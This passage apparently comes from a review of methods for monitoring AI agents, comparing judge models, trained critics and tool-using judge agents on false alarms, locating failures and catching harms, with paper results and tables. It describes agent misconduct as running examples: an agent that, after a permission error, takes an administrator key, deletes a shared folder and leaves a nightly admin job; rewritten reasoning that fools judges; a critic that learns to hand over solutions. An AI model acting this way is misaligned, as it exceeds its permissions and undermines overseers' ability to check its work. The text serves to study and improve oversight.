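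Annotators in Counsel needed 20 to 30 minutes, while annotators without critiques needed 30 to 40 for a first pass. Even this smaller gap is hard to attribute to the critiques. The two projects used different tasks and different people, and Counsel's annotators had a simpler job, since they chose one of three labels for each flag and didn't look for missed errors. A fair test would give similar runs to similar people, with and without critiques, and measure both how many errors they find and how long they take.

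If a first pass takes 40 minutes per run, rather than the two hours assumed earlier, reading 5,000 runs once to find examples of rare misconduct would take about 3,300 hours, which is still a lot of work.

### How false alarms add up over a run

A judge that reviews every step has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, a faultless 50-step run has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting at least one false flag. The chance is 18% for 10 steps and 98% for 200. To keep it to 5% over 50 steps, the judge could wrongly flag only about one correct step in 1,000.

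The 2% is a share of correct steps, so it is not comparable with Counsel's 25%, which is the share of flags that were wrong.

False flags are unlikely to be fully independent. A judge that misinterprets the shop's returns policy may falsely flag every step where the agent applies it correctly. The average would still be one false flag per 50-step run, but the flags would be concentrated in fewer runs. In the extreme case, 2% of runs would have all 50 steps falsely flagged and the rest would have none.

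Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) allowed for this build-up in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, where they tested judge models on written solutions to physics problems. In one condition, the model saw a solution one step at a time, and the whole solution counted as flagged if the model objected to any step. They reported that condition separately, partly because longer solutions give the model more chances to raise a false alarm.

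One remedy is to limit false alarms over the whole run. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) start with runs known to have succeeded and score how suspicious each looks after every step. They keep only the highest score from each run and choose a threshold that few of these scores exceed. The threshold therefore allows for long runs having more chances to produce a high score. At least 59 successful runs are needed to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of successful runs will trigger an alarm.

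The method works with any judge that gives scores, but the guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the old ones. The method also assumes that no run with a correct final result should trigger an alarm. The log-deletion run would count as a success because the 212 files are gone, so flagging the nightly job would count as a false alarm. To use the method to detect misconduct, someone would first have to collect runs in which the agent behaved acceptably throughout.

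Monitors built to detect unsafe behaviour also raise many false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that in four combinations of monitor and dataset, 39% to 58% of alarms were for safe runs.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Real mistakes also cluster. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was wrong 3 to 5% of the time after a correct step, but 40 to 58% of the time after a mistake. If a judge flags 10 steps, nine may be consequences of the first mistake, which is the one a human reviewer most needs to see. The six judges were poor at finding that first mistake, with best scores of 27% on software repair and 32% on computer tasks in a terminal. Many of their guesses were close, though. When guesses within three steps counted as correct, GPT-5.5's score on software repair rose from 22% to 49%.

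Newer methods try to improve on this by changing what the judge reads. One is LiteTrajEval, which Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*. It works in three stages:

1. A language model studies tool outputs from past runs and writes rules for recognising warnings and errors. This happens once for each kind of task.
2. For each new run, a program applies the rules, removes repeated text and shortens tool outputs until the run fits into 50,000 characters. It shortens outputs without warnings or errors first.
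3. A judge model reads the shortened run in a single call, then lists the steps where it thinks the run failed and explains why.

Phan and colleagues compared this method with the one in *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which derives rules that the agent should have followed, checks each step against them and gives a judge the list of violations. Both methods used GPT-5-mini on 73 failed runs. Of these runs, 44 came from Magentic-One, a multi-agent system that handles web and file tasks.

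| | AgentRx | LiteTrajEval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures located within three steps, Magentic-One | 45% | 83% |
| Failures located within three steps, customer service | 59% | 82% |
| Cost of all 73 runs | $2.46 | $0.42 |
| Time for all 73 runs | 4.4 hours | 31 minutes |

In one of the customer-service runs, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of the order. The shop's system could only cancel whole orders. At step 31 the agent told the customer that it could cancel just the hose, and at step 33 it cancelled the whole order. LiteTrajEval flagged both of these steps, as well as step 35, where the agent failed to recognise what it had done. AgentRx instead flagged step 11, where the agent had replied to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the shop's rules forbid. That was a real breach of the rules, but AgentRx's critique would have sent a reviewer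 to the wrong step.

The example also shows why LiteTrajEval's scores somewhat overstate its accuracy. It is allowed to list several steps, and the measure doesn't penalise wrong ones. With a margin of three steps either way, its three answers here covered every step from 28 to 38. All 73 runs had failed, so the test also doesn't show how often the method would find fault with a good run.

Shortening the record is especially risky when the judge is looking for misconduct. In the log example, the only step that returned an error was the agent's harmless first attempt to delete the files. LiteTrajEval keeps the agent's commands, so the judge would still see the later deletions, but LiteTrajEval would favour the output of the harmless attempt. Error messages are a weak guide even to ordinary failures. Without a judge model, Phan and colleagues' rules detected only 57% of the failed Magentic-One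 runs and 31% of the failed customer-service runs.

In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had more success judging steps separately. When GPT-5.4 read whole TRAIL runs, 29% of its flags on web research and 7% on software repair matched an annotated error. When it assessed individual steps, with some checks on the whole run, 82% and 86% of its flags matched.

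This gap probably overstates the benefit. About 39% of the web-research steps and 19% of the software-repair steps contain an annotated error, so flags placed at random would have beaten the judge that read whole runs. TRAIL identifies steps by long codes, and that judge would have scored nothing for recognising an error if it gave the wrong code, whereas a judge that sees one step at a time doesn't have to give a code.

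Reading steps separately can also miss problems. In one run, an agent failed to find some figures in a video and made them up. The step-level checks caught the made-up figures and a badly formed tool call, but only the checks on the whole run caught the poor search and the repeated failed attempts. A reviewer of the nightly job would also need to look at the whole run.

The human labels are part of the difficulty. Madvil and colleagues found that TRAIL's annotators blamed the same kind of malformed tool call sometimes on the model that wrote it and sometimes on the tool that rejected it. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed far more often about the first mistake, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0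 is chance, so disagreement among people can't explain most of the judges' failures on those runs.

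## Models trained to critique tool calls

The judges in Counsel were general-purpose models following a prompt. Training a critic requires examples of good critiques, or at least a way to score the ones it writes. OpenAI had both for CriticGPT, because contractors inserted the bugs and then rated the critiques. But agent runs usually come with only a pass or fail for the whole run. Three papers from August and October 2026 address this problem. In two, other models with extra information about the task judge every action. The third rewards a critic when the agent passes after reading its advice. All three measure whether agents then succeed more often.

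### Turning a pass or fail into reasons

The customer-service tasks in Counsel come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which scores a run 1 if the shop's database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires, and 0 otherwise. This score gives little information about how a run failed, because an agent that refunds the wrong item at step 12 gets the same 0 as one that goes wrong at step 3.

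Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, turn such runs into a verdict and a reason for every action:

1. Qwen3-32B attempted 500 retail training tasks five times each, with another model playing the customer.
2. A team of prompted models annotated each action. One picked out the shop rules that applied and another listed suitable tools. Three checkers then looked for a broken rule, a wrong tool, and an invented or missing argument. A final model combined their findings into a written reason and a verdict. An action counted as valid only if all three checks found nothing wrong.
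3. Small Qwen3 models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, learned to write these reasons and verdicts. These are the critics.
4. Qwen3-32B attempted the 500 tasks five more times, with a critic reviewing each action before it ran. When the critic rejected an action, the agent saw the reason and revised it. Saeidi and colleagues kept the successful runs and trained small agents on them, critiques included.

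Some of the annotating models had the full plan for the task, including the actions the agent would eventually have to take, though they were told not to blame the agent for details the customer hadn't yet mentioned. The critic has only the conversation so far, so it must learn to reach similar verdicts with less information.

In one task, a customer wanted to exchange a camera for the model with the longest zoom. An untrained 8-billion-parameter agent made the exchange at once and charged the difference to a credit card. The customer wanted to use PayPal, but by then the payment method could no longer be changed. This agent failed all four attempts. The agent trained on critiques first quoted the price and asked for confirmation, and it succeeded all four times.

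### Success on all four attempts

A shop needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent passes *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *c*. Suppose an agent passes three of four attempts. Its average success on that task, or pass^1, is 75%, but its pass^4 is zero.

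Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^4 scores. An agent that always passes the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four has an average and a pass^4 of 60%. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each task also averages 60%, but its pass^4 is only about 13% (0.6⁴).

Real agents tend to fall between having the same chance of success on every task and always passing some tasks while always failing the rest. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that GPT-5 passed 79% of attempts at τ-bench retail tasks and passed all four attempts on 58% of tasks, a score called pass^4. With an equal chance on every task, its pass^4 would have been 39%. Its pass@4, the share of tasks it passed at least once in four attempts, was 92%. Pass@4 suits problems where one good answer is enough.

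Saeidi and colleagues tested their agents on retail tasks and on three kinds of task that the agents hadn't trained on, including airline bookings. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter agent.

| Agent | Retail, average | Retail, pass^4 | Airline, average | Airline, pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.2% | 6.1% | 32.5% | 24.0% |
| Trained on successful runs without critiques | 27.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
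| Trained on successful runs with critiques | 26.1% | 16.5% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| The same, with the critic also reviewing its actions | 28.3% | 9.6% | 27.5% | 10.0% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because both agents learned from successful runs. Critiques left average success on retail about the same and raised pass^4 by 4.3 points, which amounts to passing 19 of the 115 tasks every time instead of 14. For the 8-billion-parameter agent, the number rose from 14 to 17. With so few tasks, some of these gains could be luck.

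The other rows are less encouraging. Training on retail made this agent much worse at airline tasks, and critiques recovered only part of the loss. Adding the critic at test time also cut the agent's retail pass^4, although average success rose slightly. The small agents beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on retail pass^4, as Saeidi and colleagues emphasise, but Qwen3-235B reached 27.8% without any of this training.

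The critic itself looks better when it reviews an untrained agent. Across the four kinds of task, Qwen3-32B alone had an average success rate of 31.7% and a pass^4 of 11.5%. Adding the 4-billion-parameter critic barely changed average success, at 31.8%, but raised pass^4 to 15.9%. With GPT-4.1 as an untrained critic, the figures fell to 22.8% and 6.0%, because GPT-4.1 objected to so many good actions that the agent kept revising them. The published shares imply that GPT-4.1 flagged about 66% of correct actions and the small trained critic about 18%.

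The larger critic appears to do even better, with a pass^4 of 19.5%. However, its detailed results are identical in all four domains whether it reviews Qwen3-32B or the small trained agent. One set was probably copied by mistake, so the smaller critic's results are safer to rely on.

### Critiques written with the answer in hand

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques only during training. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed runs by smaller "student" agents and judged every step. For each mistake, it wrote a one-sentence critique in the first person, then gave the action the student should have taken. The student trained on its own run with the mistake left in. After a message that a coach had flagged its last action, it had to produce the critique and the corrected action. At test time, the student works without a coach.

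Zeng and colleagues tried this on four student models and two test sets, one of customer-service tasks and the other of purchases in a simulated online store called WebShop. Compared with training on corrected actions alone, adding critiques raised success in all eight combinations of model and test set, by 8.4 percentage points on average. One combination gained 27 points, and without it the average was 5.6. Training only on the critique, with the mistake kept in view, also worked better than training only on the correction in all eight combinations, so explaining the mistake evidently taught the models something that the right action alone did not.

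The reviewer had a large advantage over anyone checking an agent's real work. For customer-service tasks, it was given the reference actions, the scoring criteria and the customer's hidden instructions. Zeng and colleagues repeated the training with a reviewer given only the information the agent had.

| Student | Untrained | Trained, reviewer had privileged information | Trained, reviewer had none |
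|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 46.6% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 52.1% | 44.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 60.3% | 57.7% |

Removing the privileged information lowered scores by 7.5 points on average. Replacing the reviewer's detailed instructions with a brief prompt lowered them by only 2.7, so knowing the answer mattered more than knowing what kinds of mistake to look for. The critiques still helped without the privileged information. Nobody has a reference answer for a job that an agent is doing for the first time, so the last column is the better guide to how useful such a reviewer would be in practice. It is still indirect evidence, because the experiment measured the students' success and not the accuracy of the critiques.

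At test time, Zeng and colleagues also let the reviewer replace any action it considered a mistake. Trained students needed fewer corrections. On WebShop, Nemotron needed 2.7 corrections per run after training, down from 6.0, but its success rate with the reviewer's help fell from 81% to 75%. The other two students tested also did worse on WebShop, though all three did better on customer service. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the mistakes the reviewer missed on WebShop had become more harmful. The reviewer also knew the target product, so it may instead have been giving away fewer right answers. Either way, fewer corrections after training don't show that the remaining mistakes are mild.

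### Rewarding advice that works

In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) train a critic, Caddie, without using verdicts on individual steps. Caddie writes a short analysis and some advice, and its reward depends on whether the agent then completes the task. The agent doesn't change during this training.

Training pauses a run at a random step and has the critic write 16 different critiques. The agent continues from the same point once for each critique, or more often if the researchers choose. The reward for critique *i* is

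*Rᵢ* = (number of successful continuations) / *N*

where *N* is the number of continuations per critique. Training then favours critiques that score above the average of their group. In the main experiments *N* was 1, so each reward was simply 1 or 0. If 4 of the 16 critiques lead to success, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each successful critique therefore gets a training signal of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each of the others about −0.6. A useless critique can score 1 by luck, if the agent would have succeeded anyway, but over many examples the luck should average out.

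Polezhaev and colleagues trained one critic for questions that require linking several facts and another for a text game set in a household. The agent and the critic, called Caddie, both used Qwen3-4B. The agent decided when to ask for advice, up to three times per run.

| Task | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B critic | Untrained Kimi K3 critic | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with passages supplied | 21.6% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
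| Questions using Wikipedia search | 10.4% | 16.1% | 19.2% | 21.1% |
| Household game | 23.8% | 20.2% | 30.2% | 49.7% |

Caddie beat Kimi K3, a far larger model, by a wide margin on two of the tasks. On Wikipedia search, the difference was within the margin of error.

Some of the benefit carried over to customer service without further training. The critic trained on Wikipedia questions raised a larger agent's success from 50.3% to 58.1% on 40 retail tasks, and from 74.4% to 78.1% on 20 airline tasks. But the critic trained with supplied passages lowered the same agent's success on web research from 48.8% to 44.5%, and advice from Kimi K3 lowered its success on airline tasks to 62.5%.

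The most useful advice depended on the agent receiving it. In web research, the small agent tended to stop too early and gained most from suggestions about what to search for, while the larger one tended to keep searching after it had the answer and gained most from being told to give it. After Polezhaev and colleagues trained the small agent to answer the questions better, the original critic added only 2 points to its success, while a new critic trained with the improved agent added 14. Caddie seems to learn the weaknesses of a particular agent as well as general good advice.

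On mathematics problems, after a few hundred training steps, the critic increasingly wrote out solutions for the agent to copy instead of giving advice. The reward encourages this because a correct solution that the agent always copies earns the maximum score.

### Why better agents don't imply better reviews

A person reviewing a run needs to know whether something went wrong and how serious it is, but a critique can help an agent without including either. In one of Polezhaev and colleagues' retail examples, the customer had dropped two exchanges and wanted only to return a water bottle. Caddie's entire advice was to call a function named "request_return" with the item's number. The original τ-bench has no return tool by that name, but the agent made the right return and passed. The same critique would be nearly useless to a human reviewer because it identifies no mistake.

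Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, measured separately how helpful critics' feedback was on mathematics problems and how well the critics told right answers from wrong ones. Critics rewarded only for the correctness of the revised answer gave more helpful feedback but remained poor at judging answers. Depending on the exact reward, they either discouraged changes, leaving errors in place, or encouraged too many, spoiling correct answers. Xi and colleagues got better results by first rewarding correct verdicts and then adding a reward for successful revisions. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), critics of generated web pages also did better when trained on both signals in stages than on either alone.

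Side effects could widen the gap. τ-bench catches unwanted changes to the shop's database, because the final database has to match the expected one exactly. But Yao and colleagues warn that an agent can still pass after making a return without the customer's confirmation. In the log-deletion example, an automatic check that looked only for the 212 files would miss far more.

Suppose Caddie's training paused that run just after "Permission denied". Advice to look for another credential might lead to success in 9 of 10 continuations, while advice to stop and ask the engineer might lead to success in only 2 of 10 if the engineer were slow to reply. The reward would then train the critic to recommend the power-seeking step. Advice that got the files deleted but didn't mention the shared folder would also receive the full reward.

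The other two methods have some protection against this. CAST's annotators check each action against written rules regardless of the result, so they could object to the borrowed key if a rule forbade it. But Saeidi and colleagues acknowledge that their critic judges the current action without modelling its later consequences, which matter most for the nightly job. Zeng and colleagues' reviewer could call the job a mistake, but their final training data includes only steps that the task's score depends on. If the score depended only on the 212 files, the data would exclude the critique of the nightly job.

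None of the three papers tests its critiques on human readers, and none had people grade the explanations, as Pisupati and colleagues did for untrained judges. Saeidi and colleagues report a failure that suggests why such a test is needed. A customer wanted to change the grill in a pending order to match one already delivered, and the agent swapped the two item numbers. The trained critic wrote that the agent had "correctly identified" both items and that all the arguments were accurate. A person who trusted that confident explanation would have approved the mistake, although the shop's system rejected the request because the item wasn't in the order.

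A person also needs more time to deal with a false flag than an agent does, since an agent can reconsider a tool call in seconds. If the small CAST critic wrongly flags 18% of correct actions, and these errors are independent, a run of 10 correct actions has about an 86% chance of at least one false flag. An agent may still perform better with such a critic, as Qwen3-32B did on pass^4, but a person would have to look into a false alarm in most of these runs.

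## Agent-as-a-Judge and reviewers that gather their own evidence

The critic that approved the swapped grill numbers could have caught the mistake by looking up the order, but like most critics of agents, it worked only from text. A judge agent can open files, query a database or search the web before it gives a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao et al., 2024) named this approach and tried it on agents that write software. Researchers have since tried it on databases, office documents and harmful behaviour.

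### How a record can mislead a reviewer

The agent writes part of the trajectory, including its reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting web agents' reasoning, without changing their actions or observations, increased judge models' rate of wrongly accepting runs by up to 90%.

An accurate record can also mislead, because it leaves out anything the agent's tools didn't report, as with the shared folder in the log example. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a slide deck to a group of colleagues at its user's request. The trajectory shows a routine internal email, but the group includes an outside address, which a reviewer would discover only by looking up the members. In one of the paper's tests, an agent replaced a user's saved payment card with a decoy. The trajectory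 showed that the agent had written a card, but not that the user's own card was gone.

The wording of the task may also sway a judge that reads only the trajectory. In tests by Setia and colleagues, such a judge caught a harmful action in 4 of 6 runs, but in 1 of 6 when the task instructions described the action as authorised. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

### How a judge agent reaches a verdict

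In November 2026 You and colleagues published a formal definition. A plain judge model computes

*ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*)

where *x* is the work under review, *C* is the context that comes with it, such as instructions and scoring criteria, and *ŷ* is the verdict. The judge can't add to *x* or *C*. A judge agent instead keeps notes, *s*, and repeats three operations:

1. *aₜ* ~ π(· | *sₜ*): it chooses a check, *a*, based on its notes so far. The rule for choosing, π, is called its policy.
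2. *oₜ* = Ω(*aₜ*): the check runs and returns a result, *o*.
3. *sₜ₊₁* = *u*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *oₜ*): it adds the result to its notes.

After the final check, the reviewer turns its notes into a verdict, *ŷ* = *g*(*s*). The policy can be a fixed list of checks, or it can select each check based on the previous result.

In one of Zhuge and colleagues' tasks, an agent must write a script that hides text in images. One requirement is that the images be 1080p and in a folder called "results". Suppose the agent reports that the images are ready. A judge agent might proceed as follows.

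| Notes so far (*s*) | Check (*a*) | Result (*o*) |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement, and the agent's report that the images are ready | List the "results" folder | Two image files |
| Two images exist in the right place | Read the size of each image | 1920 × 1080 and 1024 × 1024 |
| One image has the wrong size | None, because the evidence is sufficient | |

The reviewer concludes that the agent hasn't met the requirement, and its critique can name the faulty file. A judge that sees only the agent's report would have to guess.

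The definition covers judges that use tools, but also a judge that reconsiders its verdict after reading another judge's critique, even if neither inspects anything. It excludes several judges that vote independently, and a judge that writes a plan but never carries out the checks. In January 2026, You and colleagues had instead sorted judge agents by autonomy, from those that follow a fixed procedure to those that revise their own criteria. The newer definition is easier to apply because a reader can look for a specific check and see how the judge used its result, though it doesn't require the check to be a good one.

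### The original study on DevAI

Zhuge and colleagues built DevAI, a set of 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Many requirements depend on earlier ones. For example, a chart of results depends on loading the right data. Three open-source agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task using GPT-4o, with a 30-minute limit. None completed more than one task in full.

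Three experts then judged whether each agent had met each requirement. They spent about 58 hours on a first round, and any two of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. Some had missed evidence, such as an error message that revealed a serious bug, and some had read an ambiguous requirement differently. They debated for another 28.5 hours until they reached a consensus, which Zhuge and colleagues used as the standard. Against that standard, one expert had been wrong in the first round on almost 24% of GPT-Pilot's requirements, while a majority vote of the three experts' first-round judgements was wrong on 6%.

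The judge agent started with eight modules, but it worked best with five:

- **Graph** maps the project's files and how they depend on each other.
- **Locate** finds the files that a requirement refers to.
- **Read** opens them, including images and documents.
- **Retrieve** picks out relevant passages from the trajectory.
- **Ask** decides whether the agent has met the requirement.

The first well-known judge agent did best without planning its own checks. Zhuge and colleagues dropped its planning module because the module was unstable. They also dropped the memory of earlier verdicts, because one wrong verdict could lead to others. A module for searching code added little, since the projects had only a few hundred lines.

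On OpenHands' runs, the judge's verdicts matched the consensus on 65% of requirements when it used only the "ask" module. Adding the other modules one at a time raised agreement to 76% with the map of the project, 82% with the ability to read files and 90% with the ability to locate the right ones. Retrieving passages from the trajectory added nothing for OpenHands, although it appeared to help with the other two agents.

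The next table compares the judge agent with a plain judge model on OpenHands' runs.

| What the judge received | Plain judge model | Judge agent |
|---|---|---|
| No trajectory ("black box") | 60.38% | 90.44% |
| The trajectory as well ("gray box") | 70.76% | 92.07% in the text, 90.16% in the results table |

The 92.07% is probably an error. The results table gives that figure for MetaGPT, and the test of separate modules also gives 90.16% for OpenHands. If 90.16% is correct, the trajectory raised the plain judge's agreement by 10 points and left the judge agent's agreement about the same.

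Agreement rates also depend on how often agents succeed. According to the human consensus, OpenHands met 43% of the requirements when each was considered separately, so a judge that always answered "not met" would have agreed with people 57% of the time. The plain judge without the trajectory did only slightly better. MetaGPT met only 22%, so always answering "not met" would have scored 78% on its runs. The judge agent's 88.5% there, without the trajectory, is only about 10 points higher.

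The judge agent took about two hours and cost $30.58. The plain judge took 11 minutes but cost almost as much, at $29.63, because it didn't select what to read. The experts took 86.5 hours, which Zhuge and colleagues price at about $1,300 by assuming a wage of $15 an hour, though real experts would cost more. The study reports that the judge agent took 2% of the experts' time, but the experts' total covers three people and a long debate. One expert needed about 19 hours for the first round, so the judge agent took about a tenth of a single reviewer's time.

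### Later tests of what inspection adds

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same models judge the same runs with and without tools. They collected 516 runs of web research, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office runs, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state of the system, which the judge could then examine. They scored judges by F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). A judge with 75% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 67%.

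| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning | 59.0% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5% | 77.3% |

The gains varied with the kind of work and were 31 and 25 points on presentations but only 2 and 6 on databases. Letting the judge take more turns raised its score, but more reasoning didn't reliably help. A weak model with tools didn't always beat a strong one without them, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1% from the text alone.

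You et al. found a less consistent benefit when they compared judges on three sets of paired answers, where the judge picks the better one. A tool-using judge clearly led on one set, but on another the best models without tools matched or slightly beat it. Most of the other judges that ran checks did worse than models trained to reason. The two results are compatible, because tools help most when the decisive evidence is outside the text, and these sets offer few chances to inspect anything.

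In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) let a critic inspect the agent's environment partway through a run. They restored a copy of the environment to a chosen step and told the critic to check the work against the actual state of the apps without changing anything. The critic wrote a critique, gave a verdict and, if it found a mistake, proposed a better next step. The agent received this message and continued. Because the critic worked in a copy, it couldn't damage the original even if it disobeyed and made changes.

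Li and colleagues compared the critic with other kinds of message. A separate program used signs of the agent's uncertainty to time the messages. It sent them either by rewinding a finished run or by stepping in during the run. The table shows the change in score, in points, for agents built on Gemma 4 31B. The first number in each cell is for rewinding and the second is for stepping in.

| Message | AppWorld (simulated phone and web apps) | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebShop (online shopping) |
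|---|---|---|---|
| Critique after inspecting a copy | +2.2 / +0.2 | +5.6 / +2.7 | +5.1 / +4.2 |
| The agent's own reflection | +0.8 / +1.0 | +8.0 / +1.8 | +2.6 / +0.2 |
| Advice based on past failures | +4.5 / +4.6 | +10.7 / +8.1 | +5.5 / +5.8 |

The inspecting critic beat the agent's own reflection in four of the six comparisons and lost to advice based on past failures in all six. These figures don't isolate the value of inspection, because Li and colleagues didn't run the same critic without access to the environment. Some of the gain came from giving the agent another try. Rewinding a run and letting it continue without a message gained 4.6 points on ALFWorld and 2.4 on WebShop when guided by a program that had learned where rewinding helps.

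Another reason for caution is that a critic may not use the access it is given. The critic runs on the same model as the agent. On AppWorld, the Gemma critic made about three model calls per critique, enough to run a check or two and read the results. The critic built on Qwen3.6-35B averaged 1.06 calls. Running a check and reading the result takes at least two calls, so this critic apparently gave most of its verdicts without inspecting anything.

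### What a check of the system misses

Setia and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between reading a trajectory and inspecting a system, because they used the same judge model for both. One version of the judge saw only the trajectory, another had read-only tools for examining the system but not the trajectory, and a third had both. They tested all three on two sets of tasks designed to cause harm, one involving files and the other a web browser, and on OS-Harm, a set of computer-use runs that people had labelled as harmful or harmless.

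| Share of harms caught | Files (44 harms) | Browser (22 harms) | OS-Harm (61 harms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 68% | 23% | 67% |
| System only | 89% | 95% | 64% |
| A flag from either of those two | 93% | 95% | 77% |
| One judge with both | 91% | 91% | 69% |

The judge that saw only the system gave no verdict on 26 of the 75 browser runs. The table leaves those runs out, which makes that judge's browser results look better than they were. It also raised more false alarms, flagging 14 of 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, while the judge with the trajectory flagged 6. Accepting a flag from either judge resulted in 15 false alarms.

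Each source of evidence has gaps. The judge that inspected the system couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, whereas the trajectory recorded the deletion command. The judge also missed a keylogger, a program that records what a user types, because the program had not yet had any visible effect when the judge looked. It missed eight OS-Harm runs in which the agent obeyed a harmful instruction but left the system unchanged.

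In the log example, a judge agent that listed the server's scheduled jobs after the run would find the nightly clean-up and its administrator rights. It would probably not notice the missing shared folder unless it had a list of folders from before the run. Similarly, if another program has overwritten a file the agent wrote, the judge sees only the new contents unless it has a snapshot taken right after the agent wrote the file. If the agent has sent a message, the judge may find a copy but can't recall the message or tell who has read it.

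Running two separate judges, one with the trajectory and one with tools to inspect the system, and comparing their verdicts looks safer than giving one judge both. In Setia and colleagues' tests on OS-Harm, the judge with both made 12.6 tool calls per run, while the judge with only the tools made 24.1. In one case involving a payment card, the judge with only the tools found the harm and the judge with both missed it. The differences in harms caught are small, but the drop in checking is large and consistent.

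But separate judges cost more. With GPT-4.1, inspecting the system without the trajectory took about 90 seconds and cost $0.51 per run, compared with $0.27 for the judge that had access to both. With a cheaper DeepSeek model, the two judges cost about $0.04 and $0.02. Setia and colleagues suggest running this kind of judge once over a set of tests to discover harms that the existing automatic checks miss, then writing cheap checks for those harms. They don't recommend it for continuous monitoring.

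A reviewer may lack evidence because the relevant situation never arose. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assessed characters in a life-simulation game on 32 criteria, such as how they handle conflict. A plain judge reading the game's logs agreed with human labels 33% of the time, and a judge agent that could search the logs agreed 40% of the time. A judge that entered the game as a family member and provoked the situations it needed agreed 70% of the time. The low scores partly reflect answers of "insufficient evidence" rather than wrong verdicts, since those answers counted as disagreements whenever people had reached a verdict. Similarly, if an agent never came across an administrator key during a run, inspecting that run doesn't show what the agent would do with one. A reviewer can test this by planting a key, but the test can't replace a review of the agent's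 real work.

Judge agents can also share the blind spots of the agents they review. If both assume that a folder named "old" contains logs, the judge may never check who else uses it. Tools return facts, but the judge still chooses which facts to look for and how to interpret them. Li et al.'s critic is especially prone to this problem because it ran on the agent's own model. You et al. warn that a verdict can look well supported even though the judge checked the wrong claim or misread a result. They also point out that tools expose the judge to hostile instructions in the material it reads and let it cause side effects of its own. Read-only access prevents the side effects but doesn't stop a misleading file from influencing the verdict.

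### Agreement with people and help for people

On OpenHands' runs, the judge agent agreed with the consensus slightly more often than the best individual expert did, at 90.2% or 90.4% against 89.9%, a difference of one or two requirements. This doesn't show that the judge agent was more accurate than the experts, because the consensus may be wrong. If all three experts overlooked the same bug, a judge agent that found it would be marked wrong. Zhuge and colleagues accept that some errors probably remained after the debate. A majority vote of the three experts agreed with the consensus even more often, at 94%, but the experts' own opinions had shaped that consensus.

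The labels in OS-Harm are open to a similar doubt. People wrote them after reading the trajectories, so if the judge found harm that was visible only in the system, its finding could be counted as a false alarm. Some of the judge's 14 false alarms may therefore have been correct. For file and database tasks, Shi and colleagues used scripts that test the final state, with a manual check of the results. This is more reliable, but it measures whether the agent completed the task, and can miss misconduct by an agent that did.

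None of these studies gave a judge agent's findings to human reviewers and measured whether the reviewers judged better. Zhuge, Shi, Setia, Ryu and their colleagues compared verdicts with labels, while Li and colleagues sent the critiques back to the agent. *WeaveBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, is slightly closer to involving human reviewers in this way. Its judge agent opens the files an agent produced and follows up suspicious passages in the trajectory. A co-author spot-checked every verdict, but the study didn't test whether the judge's findings helped a person review the agent's work.

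A judge agent's findings could be easier to use than an ordinary critique. An engineer who reads that a clean-up job runs every night as administrator can confirm it with one command, without reconstructing everything the agent did. But someone still has to decide which of the agent's runs the engineer should see.

Setia and colleagues propose investigating a run further when the two separate judges disagree. In their OS-Harm results, the judges disagreed on 24 of 147 runs, and 14 of those were harmful, so more than half of a person's effort would go to real problems. But both judges passed another 14 harmful runs among the 123 on which they agreed, and a person who looked only at disagreements would miss them.

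## Side effects and broken rules behind a correct result

An agent can do what its user asked and still break a rule or change something else on the way. In the log example, the agent deleted the 212 old files, as the engineer wanted, but it also deleted a shared folder. To catch such a run, a judge has to tell it apart from one that reached the same result properly.

### The same reply after different conduct

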